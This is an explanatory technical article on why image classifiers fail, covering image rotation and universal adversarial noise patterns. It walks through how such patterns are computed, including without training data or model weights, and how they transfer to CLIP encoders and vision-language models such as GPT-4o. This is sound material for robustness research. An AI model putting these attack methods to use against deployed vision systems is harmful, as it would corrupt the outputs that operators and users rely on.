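# Fixed Noise Patterns and Image Rotation as Causes of Failure in Image Classifiers

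## How an image classifier reads a picture, and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "terrier" or "sports car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers rather than from written rules. The best match or beat people on some standard collections of photographs, but they still fail easily. Someone can compute a faint noise pattern once, add it to every photograph, and change the label on most of them, although a person would hardly see any difference. Classifiers can also fail on pictures that nobody has tampered with. For example, a classifier trained on cars standing on their wheels can mislabel a photograph of a car lying on its roof after an accident.

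The noise barely changes the picture, while overturning the car changes it a lot. In both cases the classifier changes its label even though the correct label stays the same. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, defines failure roughly this broadly, as a case where a reliable human judge would give the altered picture its old label but the classifier gives it another. Much of the research uses a narrower definition, which suits noise far better than rotation because it also requires the altered picture to lie within a set pixel distance of the original.

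### From pixels to a label

The classifier's input is a list of numbers. A common image size is 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear rule, often replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score for every label. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "car", "boat" and "sledge" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program outputs "car". People usually read these numbers as probabilities, but answers given at 0.67 are not necessarily right two times in three.

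Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs labelled photographs through the network, measures a loss (large when the correct label received a low probability), and repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce that loss. The procedure favours any regularity that separates the labels in those photographs, including regularities that come from how people take pictures. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, examined ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 categories, and found that almost all its Tibetan terriers appear as a centred close-up of the face. They call this photographer's bias. Engineers try to widen the range with data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, typically random crops. This helps less than one might hope. In the same experiments, networks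 tolerated tiny shifts in pictures that resembled the training set but lost much of that tolerance in pictures that did not, such as a dog photographed at a distance among other objects. A car on its roof presumably resembles the training pictures even less.

### Why shifts are easier than rotations

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds small grids of weights, called filters, and computes each filter's response at every position in the picture, with the same weights everywhere. The result is a feature map, a record of where the filter's pattern occurs. If the picture slides ten pixels to the right, the map slides with it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the property as

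Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x),

where Φ is the layer, T a change to the input x, and T′ the corresponding change to the output. A layer that obeys this is equivariant: its output moves or turns with the input. When T′ does nothing at all the output is invariant, which is what one wants of the final label. A network can get from equivariance to invariance by summing each map over all positions, since moving the responses around leaves their sum unchanged.

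For rotation, by contrast, Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated picture gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way, and then rotating the resulting map. If a filter responds to horizontal edges, a quarter turn of the picture makes those edges vertical, and the filter no longer responds to them. The network can detect them only if training happened to produce a matching filter for vertical edges. The same is true of every combination of edges in the later layers, including complex ones such as "windows above wheels". The architecture does not supply rotated copies of the filters, and training on upright photographs does little to produce them.

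Even for shifts the tolerance is only partial, because most networks subsample. To save computation, they keep only some positions of a map, such as every second one, so a one-pixel shift can move a sharp response from a kept position to a dropped one. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined subsampling factor is 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. With 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each shrunk and placed in a black frame, a one-pixel shift changed the top label up to about 30% of the time. With ordinary crops the figure was between 5% and 14% for two common networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, later fixed this with a different subsampling rule that gives 100% consistency under shifts, even before training. The fix works because shifting the input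 to a convolution shifts its output in the same way. Rotation has no such general property, so tolerance of it has to come from the training pictures or from a different kind of network.

### Small changes and the decision boundary

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. Suppose a tiny grey picture has the four values 100, 120, 130 and 90, and a perturbation changes them to 103, 116, 130 and 90. The changes are +3, −4, 0 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value, ignoring sign, which is 4 here. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(9 + 16) = 5. If all four values had changed by 4, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 4, but the ℓ2 norm would be 8. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore caps the change to each pixel separately, while a limit on the ℓ2 norm caps the combined change across the picture.

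*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used limits of 10 on a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 on its ℓ2 norm. The average ImageNet picture has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so each limit is about 4% of the picture's norm. The two limits are not interchangeable, because changing all 150,528 values in a picture by 10 meets the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit.

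Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that this boundary runs very close to ordinary pictures. Given a photograph and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce that label. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. With AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they turned various photographs into "ostrich" at an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255. They named such pictures adversarial examples.

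Random noise of that size does not have this effect. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of crafted changes to the largely linear behaviour of the networks. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel with a positive weight is raised by one level and each pixel with a negative weight is lowered by one, the score rises by about 1,505. If the direction of each change is chosen at random instead, the score typically changes by about 4.

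Real networks are not linear, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the distance from a picture to its nearest error is close to what a flat boundary would predict. If the boundary is flat and a picture has 3,072 values, a 1% error rate under random noise of typical length 5.54 implies an error at distance 0.23. On this account, a small error rate in noise and very many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples, even if the boundary is not strangely shaped.

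Sensor fixed-pattern noise is the constant pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture because its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity and offset. Like an attacker's pattern, it is faint and the same each time. But nobody chose its signs to suit a classifier's weights, so it probably acts more like a pattern with signs set by coin toss.

Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate change for each picture, running a new search each time. A universal perturbation is one small pattern, computed in advance, that changes the classifier's answer on most images. It can be added to a new photograph without another search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure its effect by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. This includes changes from a wrong label to the right one, so a fooling rate of 80% is not the same as an 80-point drop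 in accuracy.

### Why pixel distance does not suit rotation

Most people will not notice if a photograph is tilted by one degree. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that tilt moves points at the left and right edges up or down by about two pixels (112 × π/180 ≈ 1.95). Where a dark roofline meets a bright sky, a two-pixel shift is enough to change a pixel's value from near 0 to near 255. The ℓ∞ size of a barely visible tilt can therefore approach the maximum of 255, while the noise pattern is limited to 10.

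Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, compare altered copies of a portrait of Einstein with the original, using the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels. A visibly noisy copy and a badly compressed one each scored 309. Two slightly rotated copies scored 577 and 590, though they lost little visible quality. Any such norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position and ignores how neighbouring pixels relate, so scrambling both pictures in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged.

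Two images can also be close in pixel norm even though people see them as different. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows handwritten digits of different classes that are closer together in ℓ2 distance than a digit is to a noisy copy of itself. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), compared the family of pixel norms and several more elaborate measures with human judgement and found that none matched it. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 had used pixel norms in their attacks. Borji concludes that the limit on pixel distance has misled researchers and should be dropped. That seems too strong for noise, where a tight enough limit usually means that a person sees the same picture. For rotation the limit is useless, and researchers state the allowed range in degrees instead.

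Accuracy over a range of rotations can be measured as random, worst-case or certified accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a standard ImageNet classifier on pictures rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 24 pixels. The classifier was right on 76% of unchanged pictures. Random accuracy, with one randomly chosen change per picture, was 63%. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the classifier is right under every change tried. It was 31% over a grid of 775 combinations but 48% with only ten random tries per picture, so a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without the number of changes tried. Certified accuracy is stricter, counting only pictures for which a mathematical argument guarantees the right label over the whole range (up to a stated confidence, if the method relies on sampling).

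All of these tests use in-plane rotation, which turns the flat picture about its centre. The same sides of the object stay visible, and the road and sky turn with it. Pose, by contrast, is the object's three-dimensional orientation relative to the camera. A bystander's photograph of an overturned car may show the underbody, with the road still at the bottom of the frame. Rotating an ordinary car photograph cannot produce that view, so results on in-plane rotation are only indirect evidence about the accident scene.

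### What an attacker has to know

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the network's design and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at best submit pictures and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The distinction matters for noise because the efficient way to craft a pattern is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, and that requires the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also craft the pattern on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the pattern's success against a model it was not computed on.

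Knowing a classifier's internals hardly helps an attacker who rotates and shifts images. Engstrom and colleagues tested an attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps, and the ImageNet classifier kept 63% accuracy. Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift lowered accuracy further, to 48%. The gradient search got stuck on poor local solutions, whereas an angle and two shifts are few enough numbers to search by trial and error. Images can also be rotated by accident, without an attacker.

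### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

A classifier gives one label for the whole picture. An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so it can also fail by missing an object. NIST describes detectors as harder to fool because an attacker must defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes. A fooling rate measured on a classifier therefore cannot be applied directly to a detector.

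A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text, so its failures depend on the question. *RotBench* (2025) asked such models how far a picture had been turned. The proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded), were nearly perfect on upright pictures, and several scored above 70% on upside-down ones, but every model did very poorly at telling a 90° turn from a 270° turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked models to predict from the original what a picture would look like after a 180° turn. They often failed, though they could recognise the turned picture when shown it. Neither task requires naming the object, and a model that cannot tell how a photograph has been turned may still correctly identify what is in it.

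## How one noise pattern is computed to mislead on most images

A universal perturbation must be small, and it must change the label on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned these requirements into two conditions in 2016. They write the pattern as a list of numbers v, with one entry for each pixel value, and the classifier's label for a picture x as k(x). The pattern has to satisfy

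‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition caps the norm of the pattern at ξ. In the second, P is the probability for a photograph drawn at random, and δ is the largest share of photographs whose label the pattern may leave unchanged. With δ = 0.2, the pattern must change the label on at least 80% of photographs. Neither condition uses the correct label, so an attacker can work with unlabelled photographs. Nobody can test a pattern on every photograph, so the attacker has to compute it from a sample and hope that it also works on the rest.

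### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and takes the sample pictures one after another. For each picture x it runs these steps:

1. Add v to x and compute the label. If the label already differs from k(x), skip to the next picture.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that moves x + v across the decision boundary.
3. Add Δv to v.
4. If the norm of v now exceeds ξ, replace v with the closest pattern that is within the limit. Mathematicians call this a projection.

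After each pass through the sample, the program calculates the share of pictures that v fools. It stops if this share has reached 1 − δ and otherwise begins another pass.

Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Nobody has an efficient way to find the smallest change exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use an approximation called DeepFool. It treats the decision boundary near the picture as flat, moves the picture straight towards the boundary, checks the label, and repeats if the label has not changed. DeepFool requires the network's weights.

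The projection in step 4 depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks every entry of v by the same factor. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 10, it clips each entry separately, so 14 becomes 10 and −3 stays as it is.

A toy case with two pixel values shows how the steps interact. The pattern is then a pair (v₁, v₂). Suppose the sample has three pictures:

- Picture 1 changes label when v₁ ≥ 1.
- Picture 2 changes label when v₂ ≥ 1.
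- Picture 3 changes label when 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1.2.

The ℓ2 limit in this example is ξ = 1.5. The classifier is not yet fooled on picture 1, and the smallest push that fools it there is (1, 0), so v becomes (1, 0). Picture 2 then needs a push of (0, 1), which makes v = (1, 1). The norm of this pattern is √2 ≈ 1.41, within the limit. For picture 3, the sum is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which already exceeds 1.2, so the algorithm skips it. The final pattern fools the classifier on all three pictures, although the algorithm computed each push for only one picture.

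With the limit lowered to 1.2, the first push again gives (1, 0) and the second (1, 1), but (1, 1) is now too long, so the projection shrinks it to about (0.85, 0.85). Neither entry reaches 1, and the sum for picture 3 is 1.4 × 0.85 ≈ 1.19, just short of the required 1.2, so the pattern fools the classifier on none of the three pictures. The push for picture 3 doesn't help, because the projection that follows cancels it. Further passes end near (0.80, 0.89), which still fools the classifier on none of them.

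No pattern within this limit can fool more than one of the three pictures, and the algorithm already had a pattern that fooled one after its first step, when v was (1, 0). As written, the algorithm neither keeps the best pattern so far nor stops when the target is out of reach, so an implementation should add both. The choice of norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ limit of 1.2 would have allowed the pattern (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1.

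The algorithm looks for a universal pattern that is small enough, not the smallest one, and many such patterns exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five times and got five different patterns for the same network. The normalised inner product between any two of these patterns, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, did not exceed 0.1. Learning to recognise one pattern therefore does little to help a defender recognise another.

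### The ImageNet results of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the algorithm on six ImageNet networks. For each network, they computed a pattern from 10,000 training pictures, an average of ten per category, and tested it on 50,000 other pictures. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels. The table shows the fooling rates as percentages. Each row corresponds to the network used to compute the pattern, and each column to the network tested on the altered pictures.

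| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **78.3** | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | **77.8** | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | **93.7** | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | **93.3** | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | **84.0** | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | **78.9** |

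The bold figures, for patterns tested on the network they were computed on, range from 77.8% to 93.7%. These rates are almost as high as those on the 10,000 pictures in the sample, with the largest drop on GoogLeNet, from 80.8% to 78.9%. The patterns therefore depended very little on the particular pictures used to compute them. With an ℓ2 limit of 2,000 instead, the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%.

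At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the computed pattern fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same strength fooled it on only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to decision boundaries that have similar orientations near many different images, so a single pattern in the right direction pushes many images across them.

A pattern computed from only 500 pictures, one for every two ImageNet categories, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test pictures.

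The figures outside the diagonal measure transfer. They average 52%, so an attacker who guessed the wrong network could still expect to change about half of all labels. The rate depends heavily on the source network, with the VGG-16 pattern averaging 62% on the other five networks and the GoogLeNet pattern 43%. Transfer also differs by direction. The VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4% of pictures, but the ResNet-152 pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 47.0%. The VGG-F pattern had the highest rate on its own network but did only moderately well on the others.

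All six are convolutional networks trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels. These similarities make a pattern computed for one network more likely to mislead the others, and the table does not show how well it would work on a network trained on other data for another purpose.

### Optimising over batches of pictures

The 2016 algorithm is slow because it handles one picture at a time and runs a separate search for each. Later researchers mostly dropped the search. They treat the pattern as if it were one more set of weights and train it in the ordinary way, while the network's real weights stay fixed. In a common version, the program takes a batch of B pictures, averages their gradients, and moves every entry of the pattern by a small step η in the direction that increases the loss:

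g = (1/B) Σ ∇L(xᵢ + v), then v ← project(v + η · sign(g)).

Here L measures how far the network's output has moved from its original answer. If raising a pixel value increases L on some pictures and decreases it equally on others, the contributions cancel. Averaging therefore keeps the changes that increase L across the batch. As before, the attacker needs the weights and a supply of pictures, but this method takes far less computing per picture.

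*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compares published fooling rates for patterns tested on the network they came from. A direct method with a loss based on cosine similarity reached 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152, compared with 78.3% and 84.0% for the original algorithm. Newer methods also make better use of small samples. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports results for patterns computed on AlexNet from 500 pictures. The original algorithm fooled AlexNet on 49% of test pictures and the new method on 96%. Averaged over AlexNet and four other networks, the rates were 25% and 60%.

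An attacker may not want every image to be misclassified, since a classifier that gets everything wrong soon attracts attention. Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe patterns that fool a classifier only on images from a few chosen categories. The loss used to compute these patterns has a second term that penalises changes to the classifier's answers on other categories.

The survey's own figures give reason to doubt its rule of thumb that a pattern with a higher fooling rate on its own network will transfer better. A pattern computed on VGG-19 by one direct method fooled that network on 92.5% of pictures and the closely related VGG-16 on 83.4%, but ResNet-152 on only 35.4%. The original algorithm's pattern for VGG-19 fooled VGG-19 less often, on 77.8% of pictures, but ResNet-152 much more often, on 58.0%. It seems that optimising a pattern hard against one network can fit it to that network's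 peculiarities. Transfer probably has to be a separate aim, as it is in more recent work.

### Generator networks

An attacker can also train a second network to produce patterns instead of optimising a single pattern directly. This generator takes a list of random numbers and outputs a pattern. The program adds the pattern to a batch of pictures and runs them through the target classifier, which stays fixed. Training adjusts the generator's weights until its patterns fool the classifier. In one design that Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe, the loss is also lower when the patterns affect the classifier's internal features in different ways. Without such a term, the generator could learn to output the same pattern every time.

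A generator can produce many different patterns, but the attacker has to design and train another network. That generator reached 90.4% on GoogLeNet and 77.6% on VGG-16. Direct optimisation did about as well on GoogLeNet and much better on VGG-16, so a generator makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants variety. Later work, such as *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), applies the idea to models that match pictures with text.

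### Doing without the training pictures

An attacker may have a copy of the network but not the photographs that trained it. The earliest answer was to use no photographs at all and to make the pattern provoke the strongest possible response in every layer. If z is a picture of random noise and Aᵢ(z + v) is the list of responses in layer i, the program minimises

L = −Σ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂.

Making L small makes the responses large. When the pattern is added to an image, these responses overwhelm the ones from the image itself. The first such method fooled AlexNet on 81% of images but VGG-19 on only 44%.

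Substitute pictures turned out to be a simpler solution, so keeping the training set secret is evidently not much protection. One direct method in the survey reached 95.0% on VGG-19 with ImageNet pictures and 91.6% with COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Another method reached 86.8% with artificial jigsaw-like images instead of photographs.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, made substitute pictures from the pattern itself. They noticed that a classifier assigns different labels to different regions of a half-finished pattern, much as it would to regions of a photograph. Their program therefore adds random noise to the current pattern, cuts out and enlarges regions, and rotates, rescales or shuffles them. It then uses the results as training pictures, giving more weight to those whose classification the pattern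 has changed least. On five older ImageNet networks, the average fooling rate was 90.0%, against 88.0% for the best earlier data-free method.

A lead of two points is hard to interpret here because the results reported for the same methods differ by much more than that between papers. For one earlier data-free method, the survey lists fooling rates of 63% on VGG-16 and 71% on GoogLeNet, while the later paper by Lee and colleagues lists 90% and 46%. The two sets of experiments must have differed in some way that affects the fooling rate more than most of the improvements under discussion do.

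### Doing without the weights

The methods so far all use gradients, so they need the weights of the target or a substitute. An attacker who has neither must rely on queries, and a pattern has 150,528 entries, far too many to set by trial and error. The attacker can make noise as easy to search as rotation by considering only patterns that a short formula produces.

Procedural noise works this way. Computer graphics programs use it to draw textures such as clouds or wood grain from a handful of settings, for example the size of the grain and its direction. A single-frequency pattern is simpler still. For the pixel in row a and column b it takes the value

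v(a, b) = ξ · sign(sin(2π(f₁a + f₂b) + φ)),

which gives regular stripes of strength ξ. The numbers f₁ and f₂ set the width and angle of the stripes, and φ shifts them sideways. Instead of 150,528 entries the attacker has three numbers to choose. The attacker can try a few hundred combinations on a small set of pictures and keep the one that changes the most labels, without gradients, training data or a substitute network. The price is that the best pattern overall is unlikely to be a set of perfectly regular stripes.

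Other searches allow more freedom. Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe one that builds a striped texture from an orthogonal matrix. It tests the rows in turn and uses only the label the classifier returns. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses evolutionary search, in which a program scores a population of candidate patterns, then combines and alters the better ones.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) instead estimates gradients for models that answer in text, using how the output changes when a little random noise is added to the pattern. It reports 70,000 queries per run, which the owner of an online service would almost certainly notice. But an attacker needs to compute a universal pattern only once, and can do so on a different model from the one they attack.

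### From classifiers to CLIP

Most of the networks above are from 2012 to 2015. Many current systems use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its descendants. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on pairs of pictures and captions brings matching embeddings close together and moves mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, a program embeds one phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a terrier", and chooses the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This method, called zero-shot classification, allows the label list to change without retraining. The same comparison can find a picture for a search phrase. Many vision-language models also use a CLIP encoder to process pictures.

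An attacker does not need to know which labels or phrases a particular system will use. It is enough to move the picture's embedding away from where it should be. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, look for the pattern that minimises the average of

sim(f(x + v), f(x)),

where f is an image encoder and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. To get a pattern that transfers, they average over many publicly available encoders. Computing gradients for all of them at every step would be expensive, so at each step the program picks a few, namely those with the highest value of

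Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ).

Rᵢ is high if the current pattern has had little effect on encoder i. In the second term, n is the total number of selections so far and nᵢ is the number of times the program has chosen encoder i, so the term favours rarely chosen encoders. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 days on a graphics processor, while using all 16 took 8 days and gave about the same result.

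Huang and colleagues then tested a single pattern on nine CLIP encoders and several vision-language models that had not been used to compute it. The ℓ∞ limit was 12 levels out of 255, slightly higher than the 10 used in 2016. The table gives the percentage of the original performance that was lost. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

| Encoders in the pool | ImageNet classification | Average of eight classification sets | Finding the caption for a COCO picture | BLIP-2 captions (COCO) | LLaVA-7B captions (COCO) |
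|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 64.1 | 29.6 |

These figures are relative drops in accuracy, not fooling rates. If an encoder classifies 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly and loses 63.4% of that accuracy, its accuracy falls by 44 points to about 26%, and the fooling rate must be at least 44%.

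The number of encoders in the pool matters more than the rule for choosing among them. When Huang and colleagues replaced the rule with random choice, the average loss for a pool of 16 fell only from 69.2% to 66.9%, compared with 48.4% for a single encoder. This fits the suspicion that a pattern optimised against one network picks up that network's peculiarities, which a varied pool would average out. By 64 encoders, enlarging the pool had almost stopped strengthening the attack on ImageNet classification, though captions were still getting worse.

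Patterns made for older classifiers also have some effect on CLIP. One that other researchers had computed on GoogLeNet, without training data, lowered the nine encoders' ImageNet accuracy by an average of 27%. The best rival pattern, from the generator method for vision-language models, lowered it by 40%. Huang and colleagues used these patterns as published.

An attacker can also design a pattern to produce one chosen wrong label. In 2021 Zhang, Benz and colleagues reported that such targeted patterns transferred poorly between networks unless they belonged to the same family. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses public image collections and CLIP as the only substitute model to compute a pattern that makes many different classifiers assign the chosen label. The pattern also affected image search services, without anyone having to break into them or query them for gradients.

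### Retrieval and captions

In retrieval, a system ranks captions for a given picture or pictures for a given caption. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, computed a pattern on one CLIP encoder, again with a limit of 12/255, and tested it on photographs from Flickr. Their program calculates gradients for the next few steps and uses them, along with past gradients, to correct the current step. With two steps of lookahead, training took 553 seconds on one graphics processor.

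An attack counts as successful if it makes the top-ranked result wrong. When the models ranked captions, the attack succeeded about two thirds of the time on two CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, but only 28% and 37% of the time on two with vision transformers, a newer type of network that the source model also uses. It transferred even less well to ALBEF and TCL, which differ from CLIP in design and training, succeeding 20% and 24% of the time.

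The paper's headline figures are much higher because the attack in those tests also replaces one word of the text. When ALBEF was used to find pictures, the noise pattern alone succeeded on 21% of queries, the word change alone on 58%, and both together on 70%, so the 70% figure is mostly due to the changed word.

Zhang, Bai and Huang tested captioning with the BLIP model on COCO pictures, and its CIDEr score fell by 18.9%, from 131.4 to 106.6. In the table above, BLIP-2 also lost 18.9% with a pattern from one encoder, and it lost 64.1% with the pattern from 64 encoders. The match between BLIP and BLIP-2 is partly luck because they are different models, but it is consistent with the idea that captioning is hard to disrupt using a single substitute and much easier using many. LLaVA-7B was less affected than BLIP-2 at every pool size, so no single figure can represent vision-language models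 in general.

Some models take several pictures at once, and an attacker may control only a few of them, such as the advertisements on a web page. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed two patterns with a limit of 12/255 and added them to two pictures in each input. One term in their loss makes the model pay more attention to the altered pictures when it processes the clean ones. On tasks that require comparing or recognising what is in the pictures, seven models, including the one whose gradients were used to compute the patterns, gave wrong answers 75.8% of the time on average. This rate appears to include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates the effect of the patterns.

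Evidence on closed commercial models is more limited. Fang and colleagues tested patterns computed on LLaVA and reported success rates of 41% on Gemini 2.0, 38% on GPT-4o and 50% on Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. The attack changes the written prompt as well as the picture. On LLaVA, leaving the prompt unchanged reduced the similarity between the model's output and the attacker's chosen phrase from 0.87 to 0.69. The paper also gives the noise limit as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, and this limit matters most for comparing these rates with the others.

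## Why the same pattern works on so many images

The 2016 algorithm adds up changes computed for separate images, and those changes could have cancelled out. Since they don't, the classifier's responses to different images must have something in common. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what that is, which overlap more than they conflict.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier with two labels, "car" and "boat", computes one score from the 150,528 values of a picture x,

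s(x) = w · x + b,

and answers "car" when the score is positive. Every weight in w is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a pattern v changes every value by 10 levels, always in the direction that raises the score. As in the earlier linear example, the score rises by about 1,505, whereas random signs would typically move it by only about 4.

The new score is s(x + v) = s(x) + w · v. The last term does not contain x, so the same pattern raises the score by 1,505 for every picture. This changes boat answers to car and leaves car answers as they are, so if the two labels are equally common, the pattern can change at most half the answers. Changing the car answers requires subtracting the pattern instead.

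When a linear classifier has more than two labels, each pair i and j has its own boundary and its own best direction, wᵢ − wⱼ. With 1,000 labels, these directions span at most 999 of the 150,528 dimensions, so the classifier's weak directions still occupy a tiny part of the space of images.

### Directions to the boundary in a deep network

A deep network has no single w, but each picture x has a smallest ℓ2 change r(x) that takes it to the decision boundary. This change meets the boundary at a right angle, so mathematicians call it a normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many pictures on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and stacked the results as the columns of a matrix:

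N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

They then examined the singular values of N. Each singular value measures how much of the stacked vectors one direction accounts for, in a series of perpendicular directions that starts with the one accounting for the most. In the two-class linear case, only one singular value is above zero because all the normals lie along one line. CaffeNet's values fell quickly compared with the slow decline for random vectors, so a small set of directions contains much of what the normals have in common.

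To test whether those directions matter, they drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 directions and added it to new pictures. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for unrestricted random noise of the same norm and 85% for the pattern the algorithm found.

A rough calculation may explain the 38%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical picture, which implies a distance to the boundary of about 20,000/√150,528 ≈ 52. A random vector of norm 2,000 in the 100-dimensional span typically moves a picture 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given normal in that span. This is easily far enough to cross the boundary, but half the time the picture moves away from it. If the boundaries are flat and the normals lie wholly within the span, about 40% of pictures should cross. A random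 vector of the same norm in all 150,528 dimensions moves a picture only about 5 along its normal, so the 10% of pictures that change label are presumably unusually close to a boundary.

The experiment is good evidence that the normals are related, but it does not explain how one fixed pattern reaches 85%. Part of the gap must come from the algorithm choosing a good direction instead of a random one. But the normals of a deep network spread over more dimensions than those of a linear classifier, typically more than the number of labels.

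### Boundaries that curve around the images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found a better explanation in the curvature of the boundary. If a picture is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a move parallel to the boundary never crosses it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 13, with the picture inside and 12 from the centre, the distance is still 1, but a sideways move crosses the circle after √(13² − 12²) = 5 units in either direction. A pattern along a direction in which the boundary curves like this for most pictures can therefore push them across it whether the pattern is added or subtracted.

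To look for such directions, they took 100 training pictures, measured the curvature at the boundary point nearest each one, and averaged the results. The network was LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Random vectors from the span of the most curved shared directions fooled it on nearly 85% of new pictures, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors from the span of the normals fooled it much less often. The curved span contains many different vectors, which also explains why shuffling the sample produces nearly unrelated patterns.

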